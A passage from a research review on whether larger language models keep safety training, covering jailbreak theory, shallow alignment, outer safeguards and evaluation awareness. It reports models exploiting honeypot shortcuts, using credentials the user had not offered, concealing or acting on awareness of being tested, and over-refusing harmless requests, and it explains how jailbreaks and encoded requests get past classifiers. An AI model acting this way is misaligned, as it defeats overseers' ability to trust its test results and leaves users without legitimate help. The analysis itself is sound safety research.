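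The formula for how fast alignment changes includes the factor s(1 − s) as well as the force. This factor is largest when half of the replies are aligned, so safety should decline slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again.

The theory also predicts that a model relearns safety faster than it first learned it, even after harmful fine-tuning has hidden the effects of the earlier training. Huang and colleagues observed this for safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of text. A pull toward pretraining would not explain this by itself, because it should work against safety training the second time too.

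This simple formula includes neither model size nor k. Larger models would rebound more if safety training left them with a narrower range of replies, or if each training example had a stronger effect on their other answers. The second possibility resembles the idea that larger models learn more from each example.

### Sample efficiency

Larger models generally need less pretraining data to reach a given prediction error, a result that Bowen and colleagues credit to a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues. If the same is true of fine-tuning, larger models should learn safe behavior from fewer examples and lose it after fewer harmful ones. This would fit Canale's results on correcting models and Bowen's on corrupting them.

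Fine-tuning results support this only in part. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) trained Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 32B and Llama models from 1B to 8B on four business tasks. After 5,000 examples, larger models had a lower loss on every task, though some of that lead may come from what they learned before fine-tuning. Tripling the number of examples for the 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 models produced an improvement that depended mostly on the task, not on model size.

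Bowen's experiment used one learning rate for every model size, but that rate was probably not too high for the largest models. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for adapters was about 0.001 at all sizes, and Bowen's rate was a twentieth of that, although the two groups used different adapter settings and batch sizes.

To separate sample efficiency from elasticity, researchers would have to train models in two directions. They could take several sizes of a family with identical pretraining data and teach each model a new style until all of them used it equally often. One copy of each model would then train on text that returns it to its pretraining behavior. Another would train on text that takes it further away, with examples that the models initially find equally hard to predict. The numbers in this table are invented to show what each theory predicts:

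| Model | Examples needed to return | Examples needed to move further away |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 400 |
| Ten times larger, if only sample efficiency matters | 50 | 200 |
| Ten times larger, if only elasticity matters | 50 | 800 |

Most experiments on relearning measure only the first column, where both theories predict that the larger model returns faster. Measuring the second column would distinguish the theories, because their predictions differ there. Another test could increase the safety data along with the pretraining data so that k stays the same. The size effect should then disappear if dataset ratios caused it.

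Results on moving models away from their pretraining behavior are mixed. Canale's larger models needed fewer examples to stop giving risky answers, and Si and colleagues' larger models over-refused more after training on the same 200 refusals. Both results favor the sample-efficiency explanation. The elasticity explanation better fits NVIDIA's 530B model, which changed least after training on clean text, though it was also trained with a lower learning rate. Both effects may exist, and which is stronger may depend on the behavior.

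### Behavior that training makes rare but does not remove

Elasticity and sample efficiency concern changes to a model's parameters. A prompt can also bring back suppressed behavior without changing them. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, analyze this by treating a model as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

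P = w · P_bad + (1 − w) · P_good.

Safety training lowers w, the weight of the bad component. But a prompt full of text that the bad component would probably write, and the good one would not, raises that component's weight again. The paper proves that some prompt of length

(1/β) · (ln(1/w) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences makes the model behave almost as badly as the bad component alone. Here ε is the remaining difference in behavior, and β measures how easily one sentence distinguishes the two components.

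For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/w) is between 18 and 30 and β is between 5 and 20. If ln(1/w) is 24, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a length of 2.8 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence, because the length depends on the logarithm of w. Generating 16 replies and keeping the best one adds less than 0.3 of a sentence. The guarantee disappears only if w is zero, meaning the bad behavior is absent.

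Safety training may also increase β. Wolf and colleagues found that β was about five times as large in a model trained with RLHF as in the corresponding pretrained model. If ln(1/w) rises from 6 to 24 during training while β rises from 4 to 20, the bad component becomes tens of millions of times rarer, but the prompt length falls from 2.4 to 1.4 sentences. Wolf and colleagues present this only as a conjecture.

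The theorem doesn't specify how w and β change with model size. Larger models might have a higher β because they are better at distinguishing kinds of text, so the same prompt would affect them more. Measuring β in several sizes of one model family would test this, but the main experiments used only the 13B Llama 2 chat model. They also used a fine-tuned copy to represent the bad component, since nobody can extract the real one.

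*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to learning from examples in a prompt. The model starts with a prior probability for each possible task and updates it with every example. With two tasks, the odds of the harmful one after n examples are

(prior odds) · r^(Kn),

where r is how much more likely an example is under the harmful task and K is how efficiently the model uses each example. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000 and each example doubles them, ten examples make the harmful task about as likely as the harmless one. If safety training lowers the prior odds to 1 to 1,000,000, it takes twenty.

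A comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B fits this account. Tuning lowered the prior probability of unsafe behavior, but with enough examples the model still assigned a probability near 1 to the unsafe task being the intended one. This resembles Anil and colleagues' finding that safety training delays many-shot jailbreaking without changing how quickly the model learns from additional examples.

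Arora and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of size. They trained small transformers with 8M to 114M parameters on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on text from just one. After enough fine-tuning, the models' prior shifted abruptly to that source. Larger models needed more data before the shift, which is the opposite of what sample efficiency would lead us to expect.

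The experiment covers a narrow range of model sizes, since only the models from 22M upward could learn from examples in the prompt. Those models also differed in how often they saw the pretraining data, because the researchers equalized compute by giving the 22M model 27 passes through it and the 114M model 5. Other formulas fitted the results for real models about as well as the Bayesian one, and Arora and colleagues do not claim that language models are Bayesian learners.

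Ordinary safety tests can miss differences in the misaligned behavior that remains after safety training. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models with two kinds of pretraining. After safety fine-tuning, both kinds of model rarely produced misaligned text on their own, but prompts designed to elicit it worked better on one than on the other.

### Safety in the first few tokens

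Safety training may leave so much harmful behavior in place because it mainly changes how a reply begins. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 7B Llama 2 chat model opened with one of two stock refusals on 96.1% of harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers started its reply with a short apology and refusal.

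A developer can make a model look safe by making it likely to open with a refusal, because pretraining has already taught it how refusals continue. To test whether safety training works this way, Qi and colleagues gave chat models and their base models the same harmful answers and compared their predictions token by token. The predictions differed most in the first few tokens and much less afterward. The chat models also produced harmful content more than half the time when given enough of the beginning of a harmful answer.

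One explanation is that training rarely covers how to stop a harmful answer once it has begun. People who write example replies rarely start with a harmful answer and then change to a refusal. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom begins a harmful answer, so it gets little feedback on how to stop one.

This would also explain why harmful fine-tuning works so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on 100 harmful examples, the first tokens changed the most. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. It rose fastest between the second and fourth steps, and Huang and colleagues' formula also predicts the fastest increase in the middle.

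Shallow safety training could make larger models more vulnerable if they are better at continuing a reply consistently once it has begun, or less vulnerable if they are better at noticing that the reply is harmful. Qi and colleagues studied only 7B models, from two families, so their results don't show which is true. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' self-distillation experiment, most of the change occurred in the first tokens and the loss of safety grew with size, which hints at the first possibility. A proper test would measure what share of the difference between the chat and base models falls within the first few tokens, for every size in one family.

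Later studies have mostly compared training methods. *FalseReject* (2025) repeats the token-by-token comparison in three model families and finds that training on structured reasoning about requests affects more of the reply than the developers' own tuning. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a simple classifier can still read a safety signal from the internal activations of nine models deep into a reply. The models may therefore detect harm that they fail to stop. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow and proposes having the model assess each request before answering.

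Safety may also be concentrated in a small part of the network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites studies that trace it to 50 attention heads in Llama models, or to 5% of neurons that account for more than 90% of the effect. If larger models rely on a similarly small number of components, an attacker would have to change a smaller fraction of the network. The cited figures do not show how the number of components changes with model size.

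### Capabilities that safety training doesn't cover

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, trace jailbreaks to two problems. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly and follow instructions as well as to be safe, so an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would conflict with the other two aims. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model would not solve this, because the conflict is in the training objective, for example in the RLHF penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

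The second problem is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so a model may understand a request in a form that its safety training never included. This predicts the effect of size more clearly. A small model that can't understand the unusual form is safe by default, but a larger model that can understand it is vulnerable unless its safety training also covers that form.

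Wei and colleagues tested 30 ways of presenting 32 harmful requests. For each request, at least one method worked on each model. When the requests were in a simple text encoding, GPT-4 gave harmful replies 34% of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies only 3% of the time and unclear ones 91% of the time. With the strongest role-playing attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful replies 97% of the time, compared with 75% for GPT-4. A larger model may therefore be safer against familiar attacks but less safe against attacks that require more ability.

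OpenAI has not published the sizes of the two models compared here, and their safety training also differed. The comparison still fits Halawi and colleagues' experiment, in which only GPT-4 learned the cipher.

Attackers can also combine a model's new abilities. If a model understands 10 ways of disguising a request, an attacker can choose from 45 pairs of them, and if it understands 20, from 190 pairs. Training against each known attack is unlikely to keep up. Claude v1.3 resisted all the role-playing attacks, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but other methods succeeded on every request. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further evidence of this problem from attacks that combine several techniques.

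Wei and colleagues conclude that safety mechanisms must be as sophisticated as the capabilities they cover, a principle they call safety-capability parity. For instance, a weak model that checks the input and output of a stronger one can't flag an encoded request if it can't read the encoding. Human reviewers may have the same difficulty.

The argument assumes that safety training generalizes less well than other abilities as models grow. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and describes the causes of jailbreaks as still insufficiently understood. Some later results go against the assumption. Howe and colleagues' larger classifiers kept more of their robustness when an attack changed slightly, and Panfilov and colleagues generally found more capable models harder to attack. But those tests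 used attacks that small models could also understand, so they provide little evidence about weaknesses that appear only with new abilities. To find these weaknesses, researchers would have to identify requests that only the larger models in a family can understand, then compare how often those models refuse the disguised and plain versions.

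## Evidence from deployed frontier models

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the parameter counts of their leading models, so outsiders can't plot the models' safety against their size. The companies do publish system cards, which report on a model's tests and safeguards. When a card covers several models from one release, price gives a rough ranking by size. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Sol a lower-cost alternative to GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6 Luna the fastest and most cost-efficient of the three. For the older GPT-5.6 series, OpenAI states that Terra and Luna are smaller than Sol.

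### Smaller and larger models released together

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares Sol, Terra and Luna on difficult conversations in eight categories of forbidden content. OpenAI tested the models without the safeguards that normally surround them, so the scores reflect the models' own training. Sol, the largest, did worst in six categories, but always by less than 2 percentage points. It did best on gore, with unsafe content in 29% of replies, compared with 40% for Terra and 42% for Luna. All the gore scores are multiples of 1/65, which suggests this category has only 65 prompts. If so, Sol failed on 19 and Luna on 27, and even that gap could be due to chance.

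OpenAI also built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. If Sol resembles those models more than Luna does, this choice of cases puts Sol at a disadvantage. The comparison gives no good reason to think that size mattered in this series.

The next generation's models differed much more clearly when tested with jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which attacker models wrote prompts meant to get past earlier GPT models, and OpenAI ran the same prompts on all three GPT-6 models. The last three rows of the table come from a separate biology test without jailbreaks. Both tests again left out the outer safeguards.

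| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks resisted: high-risk biology | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Jailbreaks resisted: severe biology | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Jailbreaks resisted: moderate violence | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Jailbreaks resisted: severe violence | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Jailbreaks resisted: cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |
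| Severe biology requests answered unsafely | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Dual-use biology requests answered unsafely | 8.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| Harmless biology requests refused | 1.1% | 2.2% | 3.6% | 4.2% |

Of the three GPT-6 models, Astra resisted jailbreaks best in every category and refused the fewest harmless biology requests, so its lead doesn't seem to come from refusing more of everything. More jailbreaks worked on Luna than on Astra, even though Luna refused almost twice as many harmless requests. This fits what Meta reported about Llama 3, but it is the opposite of what happened in Si and colleagues' open models, where over-refusal grew with size.

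The order of the two cheaper models is less clear. Luna did better than Sol on cyberattack prompts, but OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may come from refusing more requests in general, including legitimate ones.

Resistance to jailbreaks differed much more between generations than within GPT-6. Averaged over the five jailbreak categories, GPT-6 Astra resisted 96% of attacks, Sol 85%, Luna 80% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 29%. Luna, the cheapest GPT-6 model, was 51 points ahead of the previous flagship and 16 points behind Astra, the most expensive. The 51-point gap overstates the improvement because the attackers aimed the prompts at earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so the GPT-6 models had learned more than how to recognize one attacker's style.

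Training may also explain some of the 16 points. OpenAI says that Sol and Luna had the same types of data and training as Astra, but the amounts may have differed. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes further investment in the safeguards trained into Astra. The company had a special reason for this investment, since Astra was its first model to reach the highest level of cyber capability in its risk framework.

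Later models aren't always more robust either. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance in both GPT-6.2 models, and that adjusting their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests only partly solved the problem.

Larger models may misbehave more when they act as agents. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises that contained a honeypot, a forbidden shortcut planted as a test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit it in 59.6% of cases and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in 19.7%. Luna's lower rate may partly reflect a lack of skill, because only about half of its attempts succeeded, compared with almost nine tenths of Sol's. In the next generation, none of the three GPT-6 models tried to exploit the honeypot.

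The more capable models also do better in Anthropic's system cards, but the cards don't allow such a direct comparison. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is less aligned than its more capable Opus and Mythos models. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also over-refused more. Anthropic reports that the more capable Opus 5 had a high rate of harmless replies to harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. These models came out at different times, so their training may differ as much as their size.

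### How long experts need to defeat the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures robustness by how long the institute's experts take to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a wide range of harmful requests. They needed 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse in one leading system and over 7 hours in another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold increase. They have still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

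Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the 40-fold figure depends heavily on the starting point. The 10-minute attack was already public, so a developer could sharply increase the measured time just by blocking published attacks, which would force the experts to invent a new one. The testers also gain experience, which shortens their times and hides some of the progress. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works on these tests at the institute, calls attack time a rough measure and expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods.

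The institute's other comparisons make it hard to attribute the improvement to model size. Davies reports that one model took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. This 30-fold difference at a fixed model size is nearly as large as the difference between the two systems, and it came from the developer's decision to defend one subject especially well. Recent models from different providers took from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

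The UK AI Security Institute also tested directly whether more capable models resist attacks better. It plotted each model's robustness to attacks from a public competition against its score on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions. The relationship was weakly positive (R² = 0.097), so GPQA score accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Davies says the main source of improvement has not been smarter models understanding what an attacker is doing and refusing to give in, which some people had expected.

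Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between capability and robustness, but their attackers were language models. In their fitted curve, a target's capability matters little when the attacker is far more capable, as skilled people may be compared with most models. GPQA scores are also only a proxy for model size, so the weak correlation doesn't rule out an effect of parameter count among equally capable models.

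### Safeguards outside the model

Developers invest in safeguards both in the model and around it. They put them at several stages, from training to monitoring after release, so that the failure of one does less damage. The International AI Safety Report (2025) calls this approach defence-in-depth.

GPT-5.6 combines refusal training with several other safeguards. Classifiers monitor the model's activations while it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. Other systems scan certain conversations and block forbidden output, and automated checks look for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. OpenAI can then restrict or ban an account. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more when the system flags a user as potentially high risk, so two people may get different answers to the same question.

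A larger model can comply with fewer attacks and still make the whole system less safe, if a classifier misses more of its harmful replies. Suppose a small model complies with 10% of attacks and the classifier misses 5% of the harmful replies. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks succeed. If a larger model complies with only 4%, but the classifier misses 20% of the harmful replies because some are in codes or languages it handles badly, 0.8% succeed. The UK AI Security Institute warns of this case, and Wei and colleagues' principle of safety-capability parity also covers it. In practice the failures aren't independent, because attackers look for prompts that defeat both the model and the classifier.

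More often, outer safeguards will make large models look better, since developers protect their most capable models most heavily. OpenAI added the new activation classifiers to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, but its system card doesn't list them for Luna, the cheapest model. Testing the three models through a normal account would therefore compare safeguards as well as sizes. The system-card tests avoid this by switching the outer safeguards off.

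The same model can also be sold with different safeguards. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. A system prompt can also make a difference. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt.

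The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of the model by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. An early variant with the outer biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all such requests. All the variants with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. The assessment took less than three weeks, so the increase in refusals is very unlikely to have come from a larger model.

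Stricter safeguards can also block more harmless requests. In SecureBio's earlier test of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on, the system refused 82.9% of the requests it was supposed to refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also wrongly blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

Developers have also changed the training itself. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from what its pretraining data contained to how its answers were graded in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material is a similar change. OpenAI also trained Astra against an automated attacker, partly to help it resist prompt injection, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions for an agent that reads it. Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. If attempts were independent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries would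 have fallen from 98% to 19%.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and letting them reason longer is another way to improve robustness without adding parameters. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. More reasoning made the models more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases the share of successful attacks approached zero as reasoning increased, although there were important exceptions. The researchers did no adversarial training for these tasks and did not adapt the reasoning to the type of attack.

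The compute a model uses to answer depends on both its size and how long it reasons. A model with N parameters needs roughly 2NT arithmetic operations to write T tokens, so a 10B model that reasons for 10,000 tokens uses as much compute as a 100B model that reasons for 1,000. Zaremba and colleagues varied T and held N fixed. They found that a given model becomes more robust when it reasons longer, which doesn't show that a model with more parameters would be more robust after the same amount of reasoning.

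The effects of model size and reasoning length are easily confused in released models. If a developer's flagship has more parameters and also reasons longer by default, comparing it with a cheaper model measures both effects at once. To separate them, a tester would need to run every size at several reasoning lengths, then compare the sizes at equal reasoning length and again at equal total compute.

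Subtracting the effect of reasoning might not work, because the benefit can depend on how robust a model already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. It found large gains from reasoning only in models that were already fairly robust, and concludes that even light fine-tuning on attacked examples should make later reasoning more effective. If larger models start out more robust, longer reasoning could widen their lead over small ones.

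More reasoning doesn't always make a model safer when it acts as an agent. In simulated coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took serious unauthorized actions, such as using login credentials the user hadn't offered, more often than its predecessor. OpenAI suspects this is partly because the model is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings. Reasoning may help a model judge whether a request is harmful and refuse it, but may also help it find a way around a restriction while trying to finish a task.

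### Models that suspect a test

All these comparisons assume that models behave in tests as they do in use. Test awareness, also called evaluation awareness, is a model's ability to detect that someone is testing it. Joe O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* describes cases in which models use this ability to appear less capable or more cooperative than they are. A model may therefore give harmful answers more often in use than in tests.

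Test awareness can even create a false trend with size. Let a be the share of test cases that a model recognizes as tests, h_test its rate of harmful behavior in those cases, and h_use its rate when it believes the situation is real. The measured rate is

a · h_test + (1 − a) · h_use.

Suppose two models both behave harmfully 5% of the time in use and in tests they don't recognize, but 1% of the time in tests they do recognize. If the smaller one recognizes 10% of the tests, its measured rate is 4.6%. If the larger one recognizes 80%, its measured rate is 1.8%. The larger model looks more than twice as safe, although the two are equally harmful in use.

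The more capable models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested. For the GPT-6 card, OpenAI had models redo about 50,000 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation and searched their written reasoning for signs of test awareness. It found them in 2.56% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol, 4.76% for GPT-6 Sol and 8.83% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate was 0.75% in the original work, which a mixture of models had done. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's November 2026 report also describes more signs of it in Claude Mythos 5.2 than in other recent Claude models.

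GPT-6 Sol took about 36% fewer seriously misaligned actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation (42 versus 66). To check whether awareness could explain the difference, OpenAI left out every task in which any of the three models had voiced suspicion. The reduction was then about 37%, so voiced awareness explains none of the improvement.

Models may also notice a test without writing that down, which is harder to detect in more capable models. OpenAI measured how well models can control their written reasoning, for instance by following an instruction to think about something unrelated. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, GPT-5.6 Sol followed such instructions 16.1% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 23.2% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. So if Astra's written reasoning shows no suspicion of a test, that is weaker evidence that it didn't notice one than it would be for the other two models. Apollo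 Research (2026) also expects more capable models to be better at concealing their awareness.

It is uncertain how much jailbreak test results are distorted when a model recognizes that it is being tested. A model that refuses a request because it is forbidden will refuse whether the request comes from a tester or a criminal. A model that believes the request is a test might even comply because it expects no real harm. The distortion is probably worse in agent tests, where the model has to decide whether anyone would notice or mind a violation.

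Developers can reduce the problem by testing on real conversations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and counted violations. The simulation predicted about the same overall rate of forbidden content as for GPT-5.5, with sexual content rising from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2. Coding work is harder to imitate because the simulation has to invent the responses of other software. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI ran the chat simulation only for Sol. Running it for Terra and Luna too would allow a comparison across model sizes on real requests.
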